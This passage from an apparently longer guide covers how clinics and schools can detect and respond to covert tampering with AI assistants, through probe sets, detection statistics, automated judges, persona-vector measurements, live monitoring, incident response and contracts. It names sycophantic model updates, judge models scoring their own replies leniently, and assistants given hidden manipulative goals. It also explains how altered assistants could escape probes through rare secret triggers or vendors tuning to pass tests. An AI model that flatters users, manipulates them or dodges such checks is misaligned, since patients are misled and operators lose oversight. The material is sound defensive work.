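| Signed replies | The provider produced this reply | A changed request, unless the signature covers that too; a harmful reply from an altered model |
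| Statistical comparison | Replies to the test prompts differ from the reference by more than chance | Rare triggers, partial substitution, or different treatment of real users |

In hardware attestation, a processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. It computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Before sending any message, the operator's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running intermediaries this way, so that the companies operating them could forward a patient's messages but not read or rewrite them. This would protect messages passing through the intermediary but would not verify the model that receives them, unless the provider also attested its own servers and included the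 model's weights in the fingerprint.

The provider could deal with tampering more directly by signing each reply, and the operator's server would then reject any that had changed on the way. The signature has to cover the request as well, because an intermediary could otherwise add a hidden goal to the tutor's instructions, and the slanted reply would still carry a valid signature. Researchers have designed schemes that link the request and reply, but Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no provider enforced this kind of protection between the operator's software and the model.

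In theory, a provider could attach to each reply a mathematical proof that a particular model computed it. Generating these proofs is still far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to generate a proof for one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights.

For now, most operators will benefit most from connecting directly to the provider and using a pinned model version. Neither requires new technology, and the direct connection removes every risk that intermediaries add. The operator loses some convenience, since a gateway can switch to another provider during an outage and combine several bills into one. A clinic that needs these features should choose a gateway that publishes where it sends requests, comes from a registered company and lets the clinic use its own account with the provider.

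A small school that buys its AI tutor from a plugin company cannot connect directly to the model provider, but it can ask the company for a written list of every service that handles pupils' messages and for the exact model version the company requests. It can also ask to see the provider's usage records, which show the model and the number of tokens for each request. If the company refuses, the school can still run the statistical comparison, provided the company discloses the full system prompt.

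## Testing for an unannounced change in behaviour

Comparing an assistant with the provider's own service can reveal that the wrong model is running, but the right model may also give patients altered replies if someone has changed its instructions, documents or memory. An operator can check for all of these changes at once by testing the replies. In the Grok and Tessa cases, users noticed the problem first. Regular tests give the operator a chance to notice before its users do.

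### Building a probe set for a therapy-support assistant

A clinic that offers an assistant to support patients between therapy sessions might test it with a probe set of 400 conversations. The group sizes below are illustrative.

| Group | Conversations | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, such as help with sleep or panic | 140 | Accurate advice in the usual manner |
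| Crisis disclosures, both direct and hinted | 60 | Immediate referral to a person or emergency service |
| Situations in which the patient needs to hear something unwelcome | 60 | Honest disagreement, kindly put |
| Long conversations | 60 | Growing dependence or a changing persona |
| Questions close to products, politics or rival treatments | 80 | Recommendations or opinions the clinic did not authorise |

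The clinic should run each crisis probe several times on the approved version, because assistants can miss emergencies even when nobody has tampered with them. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of ChatGPT Health. The assistant failed to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, and its suicide alerts were inconsistent.

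The third group is there because models tend to reassure people whatever the situation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with people who had answered 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit. An automated judge classed at least 91% of each model's replies as comforting and constructive, but 46% of the human replies. If every probe asked for comfort, the clinic could easily miss an instruction to flatter patients.

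It is important to test long conversations because harm often builds up over several turns, as the MHSafeEval tests also showed. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2026), Monperrus and Stenqvist, two developers of such tests, recommend checking how a chatbot behaves over 20, 50 or 100 exchanges as a simulated patient becomes more distressed or attached.

Most probes in the last group should not ask for a product or a political opinion. One might mention poor sleep, as a patient would, and the reviewer would check whether the assistant brings up a particular supplement. To check for political bias, the clinic can ask the same question from each political side and compare the replies.

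Clinicians should agree the scoring rules before anyone sees the results. A rule such as "gives the crisis number in its first reply" is easier to apply consistently than "responds with care". Two clinicians can score the same 50 replies separately, discuss their disagreements and rewrite any rule they interpreted differently. Later reviewers should see replies from the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which version produced each reply.

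The clinic should keep the probes secret, because a vendor could otherwise tune the assistant to pass them, and an intruder could make the altered assistant answer them as it did before. The clinic might replace a quarter of the probes every month. New probes may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the clinic should also run them on a saved copy of the approved version. It should send all probes through the page patients use, from accounts that look ordinary, because testing the model alone would miss an altered system prompt.

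### An audit with simulated patients

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes a large audit of this kind. The researchers looked for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which replies that would support most people strengthen the belief or habit that keeps a particular person ill. For example, validation may comfort someone after a bad day but reinforce the suspicions of someone prone to psychosis.

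The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot:

- agreement with a distorted belief
- reassurance that helps them avoid something
- closeness to and dependence on the chatbot
- help in playing down symptoms
- permission for, or help with, a risky action
- praise for an extreme state of mind

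Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users, with instructions to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe reply. As each user, it had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 mental health measures.

Scores for concerning behaviour were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They generally rose as conversations continued, and rose fastest when the user wanted dependence or praise for an extreme state. Simulated users without a vulnerability received significantly safer replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions were usually safer than older ones, except in the Grok family. Newer models have since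 overtaken all nine, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

The term "clinically validated" needs some qualification. Twenty-seven doctors rated individual exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49, slightly above the agreement between two doctors rating the same exchange (0.41). The judge was therefore about as reliable as one more doctor, but the doctors often disagreed. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team, who rated a third of the whole conversations, agreed with the judge more closely.

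In one check that came close to simulating an altered assistant, the researchers told Grok 4 to write replies that were either very safe or very harmful on a given measure. The judge scored the harmful reply higher than the safe one in about 98% of pairs (the median across the 13 measures). However, these replies were extreme, and someone who wants to avoid discovery would ask for milder ones.

The simulated users were trying to provoke harmful replies, so the scores do not predict how often real patients receive them. The researchers also tested the models without the system prompts, memory and other software of a finished product. A clinic can adapt the audit because the researchers have released their software and data, but it should use the same simulated user and judge each time. When GPT-5 replaced the Claude models as simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02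 to 1.9, although the model itself had not changed.

### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose 2% of the approved version's replies to the probes are harmful and the clinic wants to detect a rise to 6%. The approximate number of conversations it needs with each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Here $n = 7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016$, or about 370. The clinic would expect about 7 harmful conversations with the old version and 22 with the new one.

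Smaller changes take far more conversations to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 conversations per version, compared with about 130 for a rise from 2% to 10%. The 400 probes are enough for the first example overall, but not within each group. With 60 crisis probes, the failure rate would have to rise from 2% to roughly 16% for the same chance of detection.

Scoring conversations on a scale can reduce the number of conversations needed. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in the average score takes about 63 conversations per version. Scoring works well for detecting a general change in manner, such as a colder persona, but a few dangerous replies among hundreds would hardly move the average.

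A clinic that tests every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nobody alters the assistant. The clinic can repeat any positive test with new conversations from both versions and raise the alarm only if the second result agrees. That cuts false alarms to about one every eight years, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real rise in a given week from 80% to 64%.

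Changes that affect only a few requests are much harder to find. If a change affects a share $q$ of requests, the chance that $n$ random probes include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If the alteration affects one request in 1,000, about 3,000 probes give a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. The clinic may still not recognise the altered reply, because at an ordinary failure rate of 2%, the same probes would also produce about 60 harmful replies unrelated to tampering. To tell them apart, the clinic can run each probe that produced a harmful reply five more times on both the old and new versions. An ordinary error will often disappear on some of the repeats, whereas an altered answer should return on the new version but not on the old one.

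Running more probes won't reveal a trigger that none of them contains. If somebody has changed the advice on one medicine, the clinic has to ask about that medicine to find the change. It can write a few probes for each medicine its patients commonly take, which is more efficient than waiting for random probes to cover them. But it can't write a probe for a secret phrase that only the attacker knows.

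### Automated judges and their errors

Clinicians rarely have time to score this many conversations. The doctors in the simulated-patient audit took a median of 22 minutes to rate about 16 exchanges. At that speed, 370 conversations of eight turns would take one doctor about 68 hours, and the clinic has two versions to compare. A language model can do most of the scoring, but its mistakes make real changes harder to detect.

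Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of conversations are harmful, the judge flags 6.7% of all conversations. If the true rate rises to 6%, it flags 10.1%. The flagged rate therefore rises by only 3.4 percentage points when the true rate rises by 4, and most of the flags across both versions are errors, so the clinic needs about 1,040 conversations per version to detect the change instead of 370.

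Those error rates are assumptions, and a real judge may do worse. Kumar and colleagues compared two automated judges with experienced advice-givers. The correlation between the judges' quality scores and the average human ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.63. When choosing the better of two replies, the judges agreed with the human majority 72 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model used as a judge may also score its own replies too favourably. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models score conversations that included their own, and they rated their own replies as less concerning than the other judges did. A clinic should therefore use a judge from a different company than the assistant's model, and one that the vendor has not used to tune the assistant. When Kumar and colleagues used one judge to pick the best of 64 replies, the improvement in quality measured by a second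 judge was only 56% of that measured by the first.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

A change in behaviour can pass a large company's tests, as happened with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse doubtful ideas. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI made this change itself, so it was not tampering, but a vendor's altered update would reach users in the same way.

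In a review published that May, OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update based on the other results.

User ratings were a poor safeguard because people often enjoy flattery. A clinic can learn from OpenAI's mistake by including in its tests conversations where agreement is the wrong answer, such as one with a patient who plans to stop taking a medicine without telling her doctor. If a clinician is uneasy about a release, the clinic should delay it, even when the scores look normal, until somebody has written probes to test the concern.

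### Measuring persona inside the model

Probe sets measure what an assistant writes. Researchers can also measure its persona from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it reads and writes. In 2025 Anthropic researchers and their collaborators introduced persona vectors, directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and showed that they could use the vectors to detect changes in a model's character after further training.

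Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits. Seventeen concerned the behaviour of clinicians, including premature reassurance, excessive validation and over-intimacy. To build a vector, they instructed a model to answer questions in a way that showed the trait, then in a way that did not. They averaged the activations at one layer over each set of replies and subtracted one average from the other:

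$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives the usual way to score a new reply for a trait. The software averages the reply's activations to get $h$, then computes $s = \langle h, v \rangle$, where $v$ is the trait's vector, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Real models have thousands of numbers at each layer, but this example uses two. If warm replies average (3, 1) and cold ones (1, 2), subtracting the second from the first gives a warmth vector of (2, −1). A reply that averages (2.5, 1) then scores 4, and one that averages (1.2, 2) scores 0.4.

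In *Neural Transparency* (2025), these scores rose roughly linearly with the trait strength (1 to 5) requested in the system prompt. This is encouraging for detecting an edited prompt, but the test used only five prompts per level.

An operator that doesn't know which trait to look for could use a more general measure. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. For each model, they subtracted the average activations during role-play from the average activations during normal replies. The result is a direction called the assistant axis, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual helpful character.

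To test whether distance from the model's usual character predicts harm, the researchers gave the model a role, measured its first reply and then made harmful requests. The model complied more often when its first reply was further from its usual character. The correlations were moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so distance accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Distance alone cannot separate good characters from bad ones. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual character, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

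A therapy assistant also needs its own baseline. In simulated therapy conversations, all three models moved away from their usual character without any tampering, but stayed close to it when helping with code. The user's latest message largely determined where the next reply fell on the axis. A clinic would therefore have to run the same probes on both versions, because a week with many distressed patients could otherwise look like an alteration.

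Most clinics can't take these measurements because companies that rent out closed models provide the models' text but not their activations. A clinic or vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can take them, but an exhaustive test took Zeng and colleagues about ten hours of computing on a specialised chip for each trait. The standard method also failed for the trait "evil" in one model because the model refused to write the examples needed to build the vector.

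Internal measurements cannot replace tests of the replies. Kumar and colleagues found that models held information about whether a person needed comfort, a challenge or practical help, but their replies often did not reflect it. A change in a persona score is a good reason to read more conversations, because the text shows what patients received.

### Monitoring live conversations

Probes may miss a change that affects only certain patients or subjects, so the clinic also needs to review some real conversations. Suppose it reads 20 a day, an alteration affects 5% of them, and a reviewer recognises an altered conversation half the time. The chance of finding one is about 40% on the first day and 78% within three days. If the alteration affects only 0.5% of conversations, finding one takes about 20 days on average.

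The clinic can improve those odds by choosing only some of the conversations at random, perhaps half, and taking the rest from those that are unusually long or that mention medicines, money or self-harm. Ordinary software can also list every web address, telephone number and product name in the assistant's replies and alert staff to any that the clinic has not approved. This costs little and would catch a fraudulent payment link the first time the assistant used it.

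An automated judge can read every conversation, but staff should expect many false flags. With 200 conversations a day, a 2% rate of harm and the error rates assumed earlier, the judge would flag about 13 conversations, of which fewer than 4 would be harmful. The daily total is more useful than any single flag. If the true rate rose to 6%, the judge would flag about 20 conversations a day, and the difference would be clear within a week.

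Early detection could also help the patient in the conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first clearly concerning reply with a safer one in about 500 of their simulated conversations, then let the conversations continue. Later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, by an average of 0.41 points on the ten-point scale. This improvement is small and depends on software that can hold back a reply before the patient sees it.

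Complaints are most useful for detecting sudden or obvious changes. A button beside each reply should send a report to the clinic as well as the vendor, with the time, the subject and the version of the assistant. One person should log all the reports by subject, as in the earlier school example. The clinic also needs to record complaints its therapists hear, since some patients will mention an odd reply only at their next appointment.

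Every form of live monitoring reduces patients' privacy. A patient who expects nobody to read her words may stop confiding in the assistant when she learns that staff review samples, but if the clinic doesn't tell her, it betrays her trust. The clinic should explain the review before she starts, remove names where possible, limit access to a few trained staff and delete the copies after a fixed period. Even without her name, a detailed account of a divorce or an assault may identify her. If an outside company runs an automated judge, yet another organisation will receive her words.

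Pupils need at least as much protection. They often can't opt out, and a teacher who reads a transcript may recognise the child's writing. A school could have software count unusual links and wrong methods across all conversations, and let staff open a transcript only after a report or a sign of danger. Teachers would then see less of what pupils write, but the school would probably take longer to detect a subtle slant in the assistant's answers.

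Morrin (2026) proposes that patients donate transcripts so that researchers can link conversations to later health. This would respect patients' choices and might reveal harm that no probe anticipates. However, donors may differ from other patients, and someone who has become dependent on an assistant may not want to share those conversations. Probes contain no patient data, so the clinic should rely on them as far as it can.

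### Warning users during a conversation

An operator could also try to protect users by warning them when an assistant is manipulating them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026). All 488 participants asked for everyday advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal, and about half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the assistant's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click a label to see the relevant words, the tactic and the hidden goal.

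Without DISARM, participants moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the assistant promoted. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. Their intention to follow the advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of the assistant's ethics and intentions. Even with the warnings, about 40% of their messages showed no resistance.

The earlier experiments on hidden goals left open whether disclosure protects users. These results suggest that it can protect their beliefs, at least during one conversation. The study does not show which part of DISARM worked, and the first notice alone might have produced much of the effect.

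Nobody can yet offer this protection against a real intruder. In DISARM, the researchers knew which tactic the assistant was using because they had designed it to record its tactic and goal before each reply. An intruder would supply no such record. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human readers was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect). The two readers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

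The study also had no group in which DISARM monitored an honest assistant, so it couldn't measure the harm false warnings would do. A patient who sees an unfounded warning might ignore sound advice or stop using a service that was helping her. Until a detector works from the text alone, a clinic would do better to send suspicious replies to a trained reviewer than to label them for patients.

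## Responding to a confirmed alteration

If a clinic compares its counselling assistant's live instructions with the approved copy and finds a sentence that nobody there wrote, it has to protect the patients using the assistant, preserve the evidence and find everyone who has already received altered replies.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) general advice on cyber incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts that advice to language models. Both focus on systems and data, so a clinic has to add the clinical part of the response.

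US guidance is still changing. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, separates attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. A covert alteration can be an attack that, like a malfunction, harms people through what the assistant tells them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to add AI-specific advice on attacks to its main guide and may add a part on misuse and malfunction.

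In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published ten practices for incidents involving AI agents. The practices offer a clinic little direct help. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and that their central definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or an intentional backdoor.

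### The order of work

1. Preserve the evidence by copying the live prompt, documents, search index, memory notes and logs, and suspend automatic deletion.
2. Stop or restrict the assistant.
3. Restore an approved version of every part on a copy that users cannot reach.
4. Find the route and close it.
5. Identify the affected conversations.
6. Contact the users, starting with those in most danger.
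7. Test the restored assistant.
8. Reopen it in stages.

Some of these steps overlap. Clinicians can start to phone patients while technicians are still looking for the route.

Preserving evidence and containing the assistant can conflict. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. Its containment measures for an assistant with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A clinic that did this before copying anything could destroy its only list of affected patients. But the clinic should not leave a dangerous assistant available for the hour that copying might take. It can close the chat page at once, which doesn't change the files on the server, and then make the copies before anyone edits or deletes anything.

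Nelson and colleagues note that some organisations redirect an intruder to an isolated system to gather more evidence. They warn that the delay can be dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. A clinic should never watch an intruder through an assistant that patients are still using.

Restoring the latest backup may bring the alteration back. If someone changed the prompt of a clinic's assistant nine days ago, a three-day-old backup contains the change, so Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. The clinic also has to check the parts that look normal, because an intruder who edited the prompt may also have planted a document. The clinic has to delete that document and, if its passages remain in the search index, rebuild the index.

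Finding the intruder's route may take much longer than restoring the text. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. It recommends writing a short-term containment plan for that period before deploying the system. If the clinic reopens without knowing the route, the intruder can repeat the change. The clinic could reopen sooner by closing every plausible route, for example by replacing all passwords and keys, removing the vendor's editing rights and turning off memory and web search.

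### Switching off or falling back

A school can usually switch off a homework tutor without losing much, but a counselling service has patients who may write at night because they have nobody else to tell, and a blank page or an error message could leave them without help. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises operators to prepare a decision tree that covers what they can isolate and the consequences of doing nothing. For a crisis service, it should also cover the harm to patients from switching the assistant off.

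| Option | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off, with a notice | Tutors and shop assistants | Leaves urgent users without a reply |
| Fixed page with crisis numbers and a call-back form | Any service that people may use in distress | Cannot respond to what a user writes |
| Staff answer the messages | Urgent cases, or services with few users | Staff time, especially at night |
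| Restricted assistant without memory, retrieval or tools | The operator knows the route and has closed it | Useless if the model or prompt is still altered |

Staff can rarely take over all of an assistant's conversations. If a clinic has 200 conversations a day and each takes a clinician 15 minutes, they would need 50 hours of staff time daily. A fixed page can deal with most visitors if it sends urgent ones to a clinician on duty. The page should give only a few instructions, since even the scripted version of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa handled unexpected messages poorly.

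The clinic should keep the fixed page on a separate system with its own passwords. Otherwise an intruder who controls the website could replace the crisis number. Someone should call every number on the page once a month to check that it works.

### Records that make a reply traceable

The assistant's outputs vary, so the clinic can't find out what a patient read by asking the same question again. It needs the original replies and a record of what produced them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop listed this variation among the difficulties of investigating AI incidents.

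The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the time, the user's identity and message, the model's reply, the model's name and version, any retrieved documents, tool calls and a session number. It also recommends keeping versions of the system prompt. If an assistant has memory, the log also needs to include the notes the assistant read before each reply.

Suppose the log for reply $r$ records the prompt version $p_r$, the model version $m_r$, the set of retrieved documents $D_r$ and the set of memory notes $N_r$. If $P$, $M$, $D$ and $N$ are the altered prompts, models, documents and notes, a reply is affected when

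$$p_r \in P \;\text{ or }\; m_r \in M \;\text{ or }\; D_r \cap D \neq \varnothing \;\text{ or }\; N_r \cap N \neq \varnothing.$$

The clinic also counts every later reply in the same conversation, because the model's input for those replies included the altered one. It then adds any memory notes saved from those conversations to $N$ and repeats the search until it finds nothing new. Otherwise, a false note could keep affecting replies after the clinic restores the prompt.

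None of this requires anyone to read a patient's words, which helps reconcile tracing with data minimisation (keeping no more personal data than a purpose needs). The clinic can divide its records into three stores. The periods below are illustrative.

| Store | Contents | Access | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version log | Times, conversation numbers, and identifiers of prompts, models, documents and notes | Technical staff | 12 months |
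| Transcripts | Exact messages, replies and memory notes, encrypted | Two named clinicians acting together | 90 days |
| Contact list | The patient behind each conversation number | Clinic staff only, not the vendor | 12 months |

The clinic stores each prompt and document once and refers to it by its fingerprint. It has to save the full text because a fingerprint can show that the instructions changed but not their wording. The version log and contact list are still sensitive, because together they show who used a counselling service and when. In a school, the teachers responsible for pupils' safety would take the place of the named clinicians, and the vendor would see only conversation numbers.

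Short retention periods protect privacy but may end before anyone notices an alteration. Meta, for example, took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police, which went undetected for 72 days. That case did not involve an altered assistant, but if an alteration went undetected for as long, a clinic that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have lost those from the first six weeks. It could still use the version log to contact the patients affected in that period, but it could no longer tell them what the assistant had said.

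If the clinic has no version log, it should treat every conversation since the last confirmed good version as affected.

### Contacting the people affected

Hospitals have long had to tell patients about errors, and their rules are a useful starting point for telling users that an assistant was altered. England's duty of candour requires health-care providers to tell the patient in person after a serious safety incident, give a truthful account of what they know, apologise and follow up in writing. US guidelines for recalls of medical products add an effectiveness check to confirm that recipients received the notice and acted on it.

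The comparison with implant recalls is limited because a hospital can look up who has an implant, but a clinic can tell from its records only who received an altered reply, not who believed it. There is also little experimental evidence on the effects of notifying patients later. The DISARM experiment tested warnings during a conversation, whereas a patient notified a week later may already have stopped a medicine or cancelled an appointment.

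A clinician should contact patients, preferably the therapist they already know, because the conversation may turn to symptoms and treatment. The message should name the dates, correct the advice in specific terms and tell the patient what to do next:

> Between 3 and 12 March, our chat assistant told some patients not to contact their therapist between sessions. That advice was wrong, and we are sorry. You can call us at any time on your usual number. If you have put off asking for help, please call today.

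A clinic should tell patients which advice to ignore, rather than send a vague notice about a "technical issue". It should also say what it does not yet know, such as who made the change. It should leave links out of the message and ask patients to use a number they already have, because fraudsters may send imitations.

Contacting affected users can cause harm. A letter about a counselling service might reveal a patient's treatment to a violent partner, so staff should use the contact method the patient chose at registration. A therapist should also be ready to talk to patients who miss the assistant's altered persona.

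If an altered AI tutor taught a wrong method, the subject teacher can correct it in front of the whole class without naming anyone. If the tutor failed to refer distressed pupils, the teacher responsible for their safety should see each of them privately and then decide, with the pupil where possible, what to tell the parents. A shop whose assistant gave out a fraudulent payment link should send customers an urgent message telling them to call their bank.

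### A worked timeline for a counselling assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinic's assistant has 200 conversations a day. On day 0, an intruder uses a stolen vendor support account to add one sentence to the system prompt. The sentence discourages patients from contacting their therapists between sessions, and it stays in place for nine days, during which 750 patients have 1,800 conversations.

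| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 6, 10:00 | A patient mentions the odd advice to her therapist, who logs it as an ordinary error |
| Day 9, 09:10 | After a third similar complaint, a manager compares the live prompt with the approved copy and finds the sentence |
| Day 9, 10:00 | The clinic closes the chat and shows a fixed page with crisis numbers and a call-back form |
| Day 9, 10:05 | Technicians copy the prompt, index, notes and logs, suspend deletion and then block all vendor accounts |
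| Day 9, 12:00 | Clinicians start phoning 40 patients whose conversations mention self-harm, abuse or stopping medicine |
| Day 10 | The clinic sends a notice to all 750 patients |
| Days 10–12 | Clinicians read the suspicious conversations and phone more patients, while the vendor traces the stolen account |
| Day 13 | Technicians finish restoring every part on a separate copy, and the clinic runs its probe set |
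| Day 14 | Staff use the restored assistant |
| Day 16, 10:00 | The clinic reopens it to a fifth of patients |
| Day 19 | The clinic reopens it to everyone |

The 40 priority calls take about ten hours at 15 minutes each, so four clinicians can finish them in an afternoon. The clinicians reach 31 patients on day 9 and six on day 10, and use the emergency contacts that the other three gave at registration. Phoning all 750 patients would take nearly 190 hours, or about five working weeks for one clinician, so the rest receive the written notice first.

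An automated judge then checks the conversations for replies that discouraged contact. Suppose 180 of the 1,800 conversations contain one. If the judge flags 90% of these and 5% of the others, it flags 162 altered conversations and 81 harmless ones. Reading all 243 at five minutes each takes about 20 hours. The judge misses 18 altered conversations, so the notice has to go to everyone.

The assistant also saved 300 memory notes during the nine days. Technicians copy the notes, then remove them all from the live service. Patients may have to repeat some preferences, but facts such as allergies are safe in the medical record.

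Before reopening the assistant, the clinic should try to repeat the original change from a vendor account and confirm that the server rejects it. Passing the probe set would show that the assistant behaves well, but not that the intruder can't get back in. The clinic's director, rather than the vendor, should approve the reopening, and staff should read more conversations than usual for the first few weeks.

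Closing the assistant can also harm patients. During the seven days it is closed to them, about 1,400 conversations do not take place. If 2% of those would have involved a crisis, about 28 people in danger, or four a day, find the fixed page instead. The clinic therefore needs a clinician on duty day and night until the assistant reopens.

Two weeks after the notice, the clinic checks which patients have replied or spoken to a therapist. It phones the rest, starting with those who stopped using the assistant or missed an appointment after day 0. These patients may have followed the altered advice most closely and would be the least likely to complain.

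The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing an incident within one or two weeks of resolving it, with a focus on weaknesses in the system rather than blame. In this case, the review should start with the three days between the first complaint and the closure, which account for 600 of the 1,800 conversations. A weekly comparison of the prompt with its approved copy would have revealed the extra sentence by day 7 and kept it out of at least 400 conversations. A signed fingerprint check on a server outside the vendor's control would have rejected the sentence on day 0.

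## Assigning responsibility under contracts, law and standards

In the counselling example, the intruder got in through one of the vendor's accounts, but the clinic's staff had to phone the patients and cover the service at night. The clinic can recover the cost of that work only if its contract or the law makes the vendor responsible.

### Dividing the duties

The simplest approach is to give each duty to whoever controls the part of the assistant that it protects.

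| Party | Before an alteration | After an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Checks its training data and weights, offers dated versions and announces when it will retire them | Tells vendors which versions are affected |
| Vendor | Protects staff accounts, prompts and stored conversations, holds updates for testing and lists every intermediary | Tells the operator, hands over logs and closes the route |
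| Operator | Approves prompts and sources, keeps its own dated copies and runs the probe set | Closes the assistant, contacts users and reports to authorities |
| Professional in charge | Decides what the assistant may advise and reviews sample conversations | Judges who is in danger, corrects the advice and advises on reopening |

The professional in charge should be a named person, such as a senior therapist, a head of maths or a customer service manager. This person needs no technical skill but must have the authority to shut the assistant down without asking the vendor. The operator should run the probe set itself, even if the vendor offers to do it, because a vendor has reasons to play down its own faults.

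### Contract terms that matter

The most important term covers changes in behaviour. A clinic could propose this wording to its vendor and have a lawyer adapt it:

> The vendor will give 14 days' written notice of any change to the model, standing instructions, sources, memory or features that could affect replies, and will not apply it to our service until we agree in writing. The vendor may apply an urgent security fix at once if it tells us within 24 hours what it changed.

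The clause names each part of the assistant because a vendor could argue that a general word such as "improvements" covers almost any change. The charity behind the Tessa chatbot and its vendor disagreed about how much such a word covered.

The contract should also specify the dated model version in use and how long the vendor will keep the previous one available. Because the vendor can't keep offering a model that the developer has withdrawn, it should promise to pass on any retirement notice within a few days.

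Contracts should set a deadline for access to records. A clinic that waits three weeks for the vendor's logs can't tell which patients to phone first. Its contract should require the vendor to provide the logs within a day, in a format the clinic can search, and to keep providing them for some months after the contract ends.

Most schools have no one who could audit a software company, but they can ask for a recent report from an independent tester. They can also ask for written permission to run their own probes, because a vendor's standard terms may forbid automated testing. A hospital group or large retailer can reasonably ask to inspect the vendor's access controls and edit history as well.

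The vendor should be required to report an incident within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting one. If the period starts only when the vendor has confirmed an attack, patients could keep using the assistant for weeks while the vendor investigates. The requirement should also cover incidents at the vendor's own suppliers.

A liability cap can greatly reduce the value of an otherwise good contract. Suppose the clinic in the counselling example pays £500 a month and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or £6,000. A clinician was on duty for the 168 hours when patients could not use the assistant, and the priority calls and transcript reading took another 30 hours. At £40 an hour, this staff time costs £7,920, before any technicians' time, legal advice or compensation. The clinic should ask for a higher cap on losses from the vendor's security failures and check that the vendor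 has insurance to cover them. These terms only divide the loss between the clinic and the vendor. A customer can still claim against the business whose website misinformed him, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* illustrates.

A shop that pays £30 a month will have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go elsewhere. Schools have more bargaining power if they buy through a trust or local authority.

### The EU's AI Act

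The AI Act calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, which usually correspond to the vendor and the operator. The Act covers companies that put systems on the EU market even if they are based elsewhere, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made these amendments and postponed the strictest duties.

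| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
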